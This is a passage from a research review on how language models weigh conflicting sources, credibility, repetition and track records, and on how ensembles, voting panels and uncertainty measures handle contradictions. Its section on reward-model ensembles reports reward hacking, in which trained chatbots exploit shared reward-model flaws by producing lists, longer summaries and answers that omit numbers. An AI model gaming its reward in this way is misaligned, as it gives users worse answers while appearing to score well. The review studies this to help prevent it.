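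The models gave similar rankings, with government agencies first, newspapers second, and people and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both agencies and newspapers to people and social media accounts. All 13 also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The sources were invented and had no track record, so the study can't show whether this ranking matches real reliability. The ranking is probably sensible for a date of birth, which a civil registry records, but less so for a claim about the registry's own mistakes.

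Models don't always follow the sources they say are more credible. When the researchers asked directly which source was more credible, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour and significantly stronger in 139 of 195 comparisons, but significantly opposite to it in 38.

The models also did poorly on the abstention test. With no sources named, nothing distinguished the two tables, so a model should have chosen "Can't be answered" every time. Eight of the 13 gave that option an average probability below 10%.

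### Repetition outweighs the source

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a social media claim with extra support. The table below shows how far, on average, each kind of support moved the models away from their original preference.

| Support for the social media claim | Shift |
|---|---|
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One account's table, shown twice | 30.0 points |
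| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media claim whenever the table appeared twice. A second copy from the same account should add no weight, whereas a second account should add some if it is independent. But a second copy under the same account name moved the models 30.0 points, while a second account name without another copy moved them only 6.2. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking.

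Training worked better. The researchers kept one copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, unchanged and trained another. They gave the unchanged copy a conflict without repetition and the second copy the same conflict with one table repeated, then trained the second copy to bring its probabilities closer to the first's. A smaller term in the loss kept the trained copy's answers the same when nothing was repeated. The training conflicts involved only newspapers and people, while the test involved government agencies and social media.

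This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, when a government claim conflicted with a claim with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for the government, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. When a government claim conflicted with one from social media, the repetition effect fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

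The method teaches a model to pass the first half of the repetition test but may make it worse at the second. None of the repeated tables in training came from a second source, so the model may have learned to ignore any second copy, even one from an independent source. The researchers also accept that software could delete the duplicates in their test. That would be much harder with real documents, where copied text is often reworded.

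### Swapping two track records

A government agency's name is only indirect evidence that it is right. Zhang, Jiang and Lu gave models a record of each source's earlier reports, which is direct evidence. In the swap described earlier, one source had been right in seven of eight reports and the other in four of eight. If those records reflect the sources' true reliability, the better source's report multiplies the odds that its claim is true by 7, while the other's leaves the odds unchanged. Swapping the records should therefore change the answer unless something else in the case strongly favours one side.

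The table shows results for seven of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled cases. The first column is the share of cases in which the model named the better source when asked. The other columns show how many percentage points the model's choices moved when the researchers changed one feature.

| Model | Names the better source | Records swapped | Separate evidence, not shared | Later event, not earlier | Order of the text |
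|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

All seven models could identify the source with the better record, but the effect of swapping the records ranged from none to a complete reversal. Excluding the few cases where Qwen3.5-27B misidentified the better source made no real difference to its results.

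The time of an event should matter in these cases. Each includes a trusted record from 10:00 and asks about 14:00, so a report can supersede the record only if it describes a time after 10:00, such as noon. The order of the paragraphs should not matter. A negative figure in the last column means that the model favoured whatever came last, as Qwen3.5-27B did strongly. InternVL3.5-14B, which is not in the table, favoured whatever came first by 39.4 points.

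GPT-6 Sol responded almost perfectly to track records and time but hardly at all to independence, while GPT-5.4 showed the reverse pattern for track records and independence. Part of the contrast arises because the models had to choose one answer, so a strong response to one cue could hide the effect of another. In the test of independence, changing both sources' records from good to poor moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94.3 points, which left little room for independence to have an effect. In a separate test, however, replacing a shared observation with two independent ones moved its choices by 42.3 points.

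That separate test also splits the repetition test into three steps. First the same messenger repeats a report, then a second messenger passes on the same observation, and finally that second messenger brings a new observation. The first two steps should have no effect.

| Model | Same messenger repeats it | Second messenger, same observation | Second messenger, new observation |
|---|---|---|---|
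| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

GPT-5.4 came close to the ideal. The two worthless steps together affected Claude Opus 4.7 as much as the new observation did. Repetition had a much smaller effect here than in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, possibly because each case stated which observation a message came from.

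The Qwen models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, while the commercial models used their providers' settings. Some of the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol may therefore reflect how much each could reason before answering.

### What a weighting rule changes

Zhang, Jiang and Lu next tried to make three Qwen models use the track records by adding text just before the question. They repeated the swap on all 500 cases.

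| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The facts about the sources, restated | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The organised facts and a weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule told the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events happened. It also said that repeated reports of one observation are not independent and that the order of the text alone should not decide the answer. It did not specify which answer to choose. Adding the rule raised the effect of the swap by 39.2 and 47.2 points in the two larger models, far more than organising the facts did.

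The rule had no real effect on how the smallest model used track records, although it raised the effect of a new observation from 36.2 to 58.2 points. It also weakened Qwen3.5-27B's response to the time of events, from 82.3 to 70.5 points. Qwen3.8-27B was not in this experiment. In a related one, the researchers gave it the exact number of correct reports for each source, and swapping the records still had no effect on its choices.

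### Impossible statistics

Readers often don't know a source's track record and must judge it by the evidence it offers. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested how six models handle this situation in over a million trials. Each trial was a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, and the model had to give its own estimate. The topics were customer retention, the return on advertising and the spread of a disease.

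In the retention chats, an analyst who had studied 2,400 accounts sometimes reported 75% retention with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97–75.03%. For a simple random sample of that size, the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would need about 8 million accounts.

The researchers measured the analyst's influence by how far the model's estimate moved from the other sources' average toward the analyst's figure, as a percentage of the gap between the two. For example, when the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst reported 49%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the interval was suspicious and then estimated 52–55%, which is 82% to 91% of the way to the analyst's figure.

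When the analyst stood alone, describing a sensible method made the claim much more influential. Adding valid statistics increased its influence further, and adding impossible statistics instead produced about 74% of that increase. Impossible numbers should not make a claim more persuasive than no numbers, though a model might reasonably treat the interval as a typing error and keep some trust in the method.

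The models could often find the faults when they reviewed the analyst's claim alone. They identified the impossible interval in 95% to 100% of reviews. Five models caught an implausibly high correlation in the disease data in 75% to 97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 caught it in 20%. No model caught the fault in the advertising data in more than 23% of reviews. The analyst reported a *p*-value of 0.00003 for an experiment that divided 14 regions into two equal groups. There are 3,432 ways to do this, so the *p*-value cannot be below 1 ÷ 3,432, or about 0.0003. The models therefore trusted the advertising figures mostly because they did not recognise the fault. The retention results are the clearest case of models not using what they could work out.

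In the retention chats, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the impossible interval only 12% to 29% of the time. When they did, they still endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time.

Warnings helped, but they also led models to give good evidence less weight. The table shows the analyst's influence first with impossible statistics, then with valid ones.

| Model | No warning | Told to check the statistics | Given the exact checks |
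|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |

Telling the models to check the statistics reduced the influence of valid statistics in all six. Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings produce general suspicion instead of better judgement. Their figures only partly support this, because the list of exact checks widened the gap in influence between valid and impossible statistics in every model. In Claude Opus 4.5 the gap grew from 0.01 to 0.22. However, the list named the faults that the researchers had planted, which nobody could do in ordinary use.

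### Why knowing is different from using

When a model is asked directly which source is more reliable, it only has to compare the sources. When it is asked about something else, it has to compare their reliability without being prompted and then use that comparison in its answer, and it can fail at either step.

The first step seems to fail with the impossible statistics. Pradhan and Goley trained probes on the activations of two models to separate valid from impossible numbers, training on one topic and testing on another. The probes scored 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, when the models read a claim alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 when the same claim appeared among four sources. The simplest explanation is that the models did not check the numbers when other sources were present, though they may have stored the information in a form the probes could not detect.

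The second step is a better explanation for the two larger Qwen models that improved with a weighting rule. Restating the facts helped somewhat, which suggests that the records were not prominent enough when the models chose. But the rule added no facts about the sources, so the rest of the improvement must have come from telling the models how to use the facts they had.

A medical example shows the same gap between recognizing how sources are related and using that information. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models on two reports from one HIV trial and a report from a different trial. It found that GPT-5.5 identified which reports shared a trial in ten out of ten calls, but counted the later report as independent support in four out of five. Grouping the reports by trial reduced this to none out of five for GPT-5.5, while a Qwen model and a Gemma model still made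 the mistake every time. The samples are tiny, but grouping is easy to try.

Models may also rely on recency, which is an easier cue to use than reliability. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested models on conflicting text, figures and forecasts, and found that models followed the newest information more consistently than explicit statements about reliability.

Strong models can weigh sources very accurately when the prompt states how reliable the reports are and how strongly they depend on each other, as it did in the artificial worlds of Shao and colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two strong models that did worse when told to count each source once, followed that instruction in all 744 cases where the reports erred independently. Their average squared error rose by 0.044, almost exactly the error that following the rule would add to perfect answers, so their answers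 without it must have been nearly perfect. GPT-6 Luna matched the rule in only 165 cases, but its error fell by 0.014 because its original answers were worse. Developers should therefore test a weighting rule on the model they plan to use, and measure whether its answers improve rather than whether it follows the rule.

### Setting the weights outside the model

Software can also weigh the sources before the language model reads them. The simplest method gives each type of source a fixed weight. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by that weight. A forum post with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5 scores 0.45, so it ranks below a health agency's page with a similarity of 0.7 and a weight of 0.9, which scores 0.63. On 120 health documents, the share of relevant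 documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The method works only if labels show which sources are weak, and somebody has to choose the weights.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) estimates the weights from agreement between sources, using the same kind of loop as the Dawid–Skene method. A language model answers a set of test questions from each source separately. A weighted vote, with equal weights at first, then picks the winning answers. Each source gets a new weight based on how often it agrees with the winners, ignoring questions on which it has no information, and the vote is repeated with the new weights.

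In one of their examples, the question is when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* returns. Two sources gave November 2018 and one gave the correct answer, November 2017, so a majority vote would be wrong. The method had estimated the reliability of the first two sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and the third at 0.89, so it chose 2017.

The team also applied the method to real people's claims, using news articles for comparison. It estimated one politician's reliability at 0.175, and fact-checkers had found a proportion of 0.165 of the claims true. For a social media account that posts breaking news, the estimate was 0.660 and the true figure was 0.738.

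### The circularity of agreement

The method by Hwang and colleagues gives more weight to answers from reliable sources, and judges a source's reliability by whether its answers appear correct. This works when the correct answers start out with most of the weight. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) names two assumptions that many such methods share. One is that a source is equally reliable on every question, which is false for a newspaper that covers politics well and medicine poorly. The other is that sources do not copy each other, so true answers tend to coincide while false ones differ.

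Three websites that republish the same feed can outvote two independent ones on every question and earn perfect scores, like the annotators who shared a misleading guide. A source that is first with a true story can score too low because no other source has confirmed it yet. This may partly explain why the method underestimated the breaking-news account, since Hwang and colleagues found few other sources for its recent posts.

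Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, break the circle with human ratings of some documents. Their system gives each document a trust score *t* between 0 and 1. A language model compares the documents in pairs, and the system then looks for scores that keep two penalties small:

(*t*₁ − *t*₂)² for each pair that agrees, and (*t*₁ + *t*₂ − 1)² for each pair that conflicts.

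The first penalty pushes agreeing documents towards the same score, and the second pushes conflicting documents towards opposite scores. But replacing every score *t* with 1 − *t* leaves both penalties unchanged, so the comparisons alone, like the annotators' agreement rates, cannot show which side is right.

A third penalty, for departing from the human ratings, determines which side of a contradiction gets the higher score. Suppose documents A and B agree and C contradicts both. If a person rates C as reliable, with a target score of 0.9, the penalties all reach zero when C has 0.9 and A and B each have 0.1. The single rating outweighs the two-to-one majority and also sets the scores of A and B, which nobody rated. Scoring unrated documents this way is useful because people can rate only a small part of a large collection.

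Li and Chen tested the system on 300 questions from each of three datasets and planted false documents for half of the questions. When 30% of the documents had ratings, the share of true documents among the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%. The share of responses that contained the correct answer was 3 to 11 percentage points higher than with the best competing method.

A test with Gemini 2.5 Flash on one dataset compared ways of using the scores.

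| Use of the trust scores | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Shown to the model beside each document | 35% |
| Used to choose the documents | 41% |
| Both | 46% |

Choosing better documents helped more than showing the model the scores and letting it weigh them. This fits other evidence that models underuse the information they have about reliability.

Some of the improvement depends on favourable test conditions. Two of the datasets did not record where documents came from, so the researchers assigned true documents to one set of invented sources and false ones to another. Documents from the same source were therefore either all true or all false, which made the task easier. Without these source links, the system answered 44% of questions correctly instead of 49%. It answered 36% correctly when it used the ratings without spreading them to other documents, so spreading them still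 helped.

The ratings were also simulated. The system still beat a version without ratings when 40% of them were wrong, but those errors were random, so they partly cancelled out. Li and Chen suggest collecting real ratings from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on answers. But users who share a misconception would mark down the same correct documents, and the system would then spread those low ratings to every document that agrees with the correct ones.

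## Do ensembles reveal and resolve contradictions?

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. A developer can compare their answers instead of weighing each source separately. Disagreement among the models may indicate conflicting evidence, and averaging or voting combines their answers into one. Combining answers works well against errors that only a few models make. But models that learn from the same contradictory sources tend to agree, so comparing their answers can fail to reveal the contradiction at all.

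### How an ensemble works

The usual method comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016). The developer trains several copies of one network, five by default, on the same data. Each copy starts from different random weights and trains on the examples in a different order, so the copies make slightly different predictions. The system then averages their probabilities. If five classifiers give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the ensemble's probability is 0.7.

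An older way to make an ensemble's members differ is to give each one a random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks usually do better with more data.

### Measuring the disagreement

An average of 0.5 can mean that every member is unsure, or that half of them are sure of one answer and half of the other. Entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is, can separate these cases. For a prediction *p* it is

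*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*),

where the sum runs over the possible answers *y*. It is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split between two.

Let *p̄* be the average of the predictions *p*₁ to *p*ₘ of *M* members. The entropy of *p̄* is the ensemble's total uncertainty. Because *p̄* is an average, its entropy is also the average over the members of −Σ *p*ᵢ(*y*) log₂ *p̄*(*y*). Subtracting the members' average entropy leaves

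*H*(*p̄*) − average of *H*(*p*ᵢ) = average of Σ *p*ᵢ(*y*) log₂ [*p*ᵢ(*y*) ÷ *p̄*(*y*)].

The right-hand side is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each member and the ensemble. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all members give the same prediction. It is called mutual information because it is also the expected number of bits learned about the answer by finding out which member's probabilities were correct. Total uncertainty is therefore the average member entropy plus the mutual information.

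| Two members' probabilities for "cat" | Total uncertainty | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits | 0 bits |

Researchers usually treat the average entropy of the members' predictions as data uncertainty, which gathering more similar data would not reduce, and the mutual information as model uncertainty, which more data would reduce. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard for choosing which examples to label next, deciding when to abstain and spotting unfamiliar inputs.

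*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) gives the matching split for numerical answers, in which the total variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their estimates. If one member puts a car at 40 m and another at 50 m, each with a standard deviation of 1 m, the total variance is 1 + 25 = 26 m², so the standard deviation is about 5.1 m. Unlike inverse-variance weighting, this method gives a larger stated error when the estimates are further apart.

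The entropy split does not cleanly separate model uncertainty from data uncertainty. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) point out that mutual information is not highest when the least is known about the correct probability. If every probability of "cat" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, about half as much as for the members at 0.9 and 0.1. The average member entropy is also a poor guide to data uncertainty until the members have learned the task. If five barely trained networks all give 0.5 for a sharp photo of a cat, their average entropy is a full bit, but more training would remove this apparent data uncertainty.

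### Why the members agree when the sources do not

In the earlier example, 60 of 100 annotators labelled a blurry photo "cat" and 40 labelled it "dog". Cross-entropy training leads a network to reproduce those proportions, so every ensemble member's predicted probability of "cat" approaches 0.6, whatever its starting weights. When all the members predict 0.6, the mutual information is zero, even though the annotators disagreed. More labels in the same proportions would only bring the predictions closer together. This argument assumes well-trained members, and networks that see few labels may still disagree about such a photo.

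The conflict shows up in the average member entropy, which is 0.97 bits. But a single network that outputs 0.6 has the same entropy, so the ensemble adds nothing here. It also doesn't resolve the conflict, since the average is still 0.6 and the answer is still "cat". And it doesn't protect against faults in the shared data, since the doubled "dog" labels in the earlier example would skew every member in the same way.

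Ensemble members can also disagree when no sources conflict. If a developer trains an ensemble only on clear photos of cats and dogs and then shows it a fox, some members may answer "cat" and others "dog". No annotators disagreed about the fox, because none of them saw it. Disagreement within an ensemble shows where training did not determine the answer, whether or not sources conflict there.

A developer can make an ensemble reveal conflicts between sources by giving each member a different source. Cao and colleagues' camera-only and lidar-only detectors worked this way. Similarly, networks trained on different hospitals' labels should disagree about the kinds of scan that the hospitals label differently. Some of their disagreement would still come from chance differences in training. Training a small ensemble for each hospital would help show how much, because disagreement within one hospital's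 ensemble cannot come from a conflict between the hospitals.

### Ensembles of reward models

A chatbot in training can learn to exploit flaws in its reward model. Past some point the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. An ensemble of reward models should help if its members overrate different answers.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), compares three ways to combine the scores. One takes the average, another takes the minimum, and the third subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from the average. The table shows the results for three invented answers, with the variance multiplied by 0.5 in the third method.

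| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Average | Minimum | Average minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Poor, but one model overrates it | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Poor, but all five overrate it | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |

The average ranks the answer that one model overrated above the good answer, while the other two rules rank it below. All three rules rank the answer that every model overrated above the good answer.

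Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained five small ones, which differed only in their random seeds, on its choices. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of these choices to imitate disagreement between annotators. They combined the five models' scores by taking the average, taking the minimum, or subtracting a penalty for variance from the average. A system then picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. With flipped labels, the average still led to overoptimisation, but the other two methods did not. All three gave better final answers than a typical single reward model, by up to about 30% without flipped labels and 70% or 75% with them (the paper gives both figures).

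When they trained the chatbot instead, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers.

Randomly flipped labels are an easy test for ensembles because the errors do not favour any particular kind of answer. *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), used real human preferences for two of its three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. The researchers pretrained five networks from scratch, then trained each one five times as a reward model, using different random seeds throughout. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than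 half the time.

These differences improved the ensembles. In a summarisation task, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with those of the original system. Summaries chosen by an ensemble whose members came from five pretraining runs won 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. Averaging the members' scores was usually the best way to combine them or close to it, while taking the minimum was generally worse.

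Taking a minimum also requires the scores to be on the same scale, which training on comparisons does not guarantee. If one reward model scored every answer to a prompt five points lower than the others did, the minimum would always be that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the training loss to pull the scores for each pair of answers towards zero.

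The ensembles still failed when all the members made the same mistake. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after training with the ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists. In the summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise. The researchers suggest that training makes the chatbot's answers very different from the data the reward models learned from, and that the reward models all extrapolate to these answers in the same wrong way.

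### Later work on shared errors

Since then, researchers have reduced the computation that reward-model ensembles need, but adding models still does not remove errors they all share. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some designs in which the members share most of one network, and others that average the weights of several reward models into a single model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models have no bias in common, the gap between the ideal result and the result of training on the average of *n* of them shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

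In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a small model learned to solve school maths problems using the average judgment of four language models as its reward. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator. But after an early improvement, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, by Afrin and Shihab (2026), explains why disagreement gives no warning of this. Suppose each of *J* models makes an error that consists of a shared part *c* and an independent part *u* of its own. Then

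variance of the average's error = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*) ÷ *J*

expected disagreement = Var(*u*) × (*J* − 1) ÷ *J*.

Only the first formula includes the shared error *c*. With five models and Var(*u*) equal to 1, raising Var(*c*) from 0 to 1 raises the variance of the average's error from 0.2 to 1.2, but the expected disagreement stays at 0.8.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can measure the shared error from the scores alone. If an answer were one point better than it is and every model underrated it by one point more, the scores would be the same. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as a human check or a problem with a known solution.

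They then compared ways of combining five evaluator models to choose among 32 answers to a maths problem. Choosing by the average gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 test problems, compared with 10.8% for both the minimum and the variance penalty, and 7.5% for the best single evaluator. None of these rules was distinguishable from the average. The percentages are low mainly because the small model that wrote the answers had produced a correct one for only 41% of the problems. Although the five evaluators were partly redundant, using all of them raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points compared with using one at a time.

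### When does voting help?

Language models from different companies can also form an ensemble, often called a panel, and vote. The case for voting goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As Kohli states it, if every voter is better than chance and votes independently, adding voters raises the majority's accuracy, which approaches 100%. On a question with two answers, three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time, and nine do so 90% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right just 27% of the time.

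The voters should also be about equally accurate, or their votes should be weighted by accuracy. Otherwise weak voters can outvote a strong one, as in the earlier example of three unequal annotators.

The voters must be independent as a whole group, not just in pairs. Suppose models A, B and C answer four equally common kinds of question. The table shows which models get each kind wrong in two imaginary panels.

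| Kind of question | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | A and B | A |
| Second | A and C | B |
| Third | B and C | C |
| Fourth | None | A, B and C |
| Majority is right | 25% of the time | 75% of the time |

In both panels, each model is wrong half the time and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, so the errors of any two models are uncorrelated. The majority is still right three times as often in the second panel, but all the models in that panel are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, while at least one model in the first panel is always right.

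A vote cannot produce a correct answer that none of the models gave, so *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures how often every model is wrong at once. On 330 maths problems, 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 17, or 5.2%, which limits any vote among them to 94.8% accuracy. Calculations from the pairwise correlations between models predicted that all of them would be wrong on only about 2%. Some of the 17 problems may have had faulty answer keys, or correct answers that the grading program failed to recognise, so the true limit may be higher.

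The format of the questions also affected how often all the models were wrong. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. When the questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got practically every question right. When the models had to write their own answers, every model got the same 10 wrong. Lucky guesses probably explain part of this difference.

### How panels perform in practice

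The next table compares majority votes with the best single member of each ensemble. The first four rows come from Kohli's nine models and include the accuracy the vote would have reached if the models' errors had been independent. The last row comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models.

| Task | Majority vote | Best single model | Vote if errors were independent |
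|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Sentence pairs, third set | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% | Not calculated |

For 98.4% of the law questions, at least one model chose the right answer. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could often outvote the models that were right. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models and found that the vote was less accurate than the group's best member, by an average of 10 percentage points on hard questions and 2 on easier ones.

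These comparisons somewhat understate the benefit of voting, because a developer needs questions with known answers to identify the best model. Without them, the developer might pick any of the models. On the first set of sentence pairs, Kohli's nine models averaged 67.5%, so the vote scored 4.5 points higher than a randomly chosen model would on average.

Disagreement within a panel is also a useful sign that its answer may be wrong. When at least one of the nine models dissented, the panel was right on only 63.1% of the pairs, much less often than when it was unanimous, so a developer could send the disputed cases to a person. Disagreement among the models is a much weaker guide to where people disagree, since its correlation with disagreement among 100 human annotators was only 0.30.

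### What diversity adds

Developers often choose models from different companies, hoping they will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, compared with 33% and 13% if their errors had been random. Coming from the same company added only 2 to 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about 8 on the one leaderboard that recorded it, so most of the excess agreement remains between models with different companies and architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

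Other studies also find that correlations are lower across model families, but not by much.

| Study | Error correlation within families | Across families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, first set of sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Even the largest of these reductions barely affected how often two models were wrong together. Gorbett and colleagues used probes to classify claims as true or false from each model's activations. With one kind of probe, both models were classified as treating a false claim as true for 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With another kind, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families did not help. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, largely because some models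 were much more accurate than others. A developer choosing a second model to check the first should therefore consider its accuracy before its family.

Kohli's results support this. The three pairs with the most similar errors each paired models from different companies, and keeping only the best model from each of the seven families reduced the panel's effective number of independent votes from 2.2 to 1.9. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all missed the same six of 46 science questions, and that they tended to give their shared wrong answers with high confidence.

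Diversity helps more when the members are equally good. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three separate answers from the best model. The mixed group's errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated answers, and its combined answer was right 2.7 percentage points more often on average. On maths problems, where the different models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. There is less evidence on diversity of training data. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained models on different samples from one collection of text, but they also started them from different random weights, so their results do not show how much the data contributed.

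Developers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this test caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in writing. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these look the same as agreement on a correct answer. Training models not to contradict themselves can therefore make the test less useful without making their shared answers more accurate.

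## Do uncertainty estimates show that the evidence conflicts?

Comparing an ensemble's members cannot reveal a contradiction that all of them learned in the same way. Using a single model's predicted probability is simpler, but a probability of 50% can mean either that the model has no evidence or that it has strong evidence on both sides. Almost any new information helps when there is no evidence, but when strong evidence conflicts, one more report of the same kind changes little, and it is usually more useful to find out why the sources disagree.

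A coin shows the difference. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, someone who has seen *k* heads in *n* tosses should give the next toss a probability of heads of

(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of heads by adding one head and one tail to the observed counts. It gives 0.5 for both one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate rises to 3 ÷ 5, or 0.60, and the second to 22 ÷ 43, or about 0.51.

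For a yes-or-no question and sources of known reliability, the probability alone is enough to interpret later reports. If the odds start even and two sources that are each right 90% of the time contradict each other, the odds stay even. A third such source then moves them to 9 to 1, just as it would if the first two had never reported. But reliability figures are estimates too, and a contradiction is a reason to doubt that both sources are as good as expected. Two independent sources disagree 18% of the time if each is 90% reliable, and 48% of the time if each is 60% reliable. A probability of 50% doesn't show that the sources disagreed, so it omits this evidence about their reliability.

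### Counting evidence with a Dirichlet distribution

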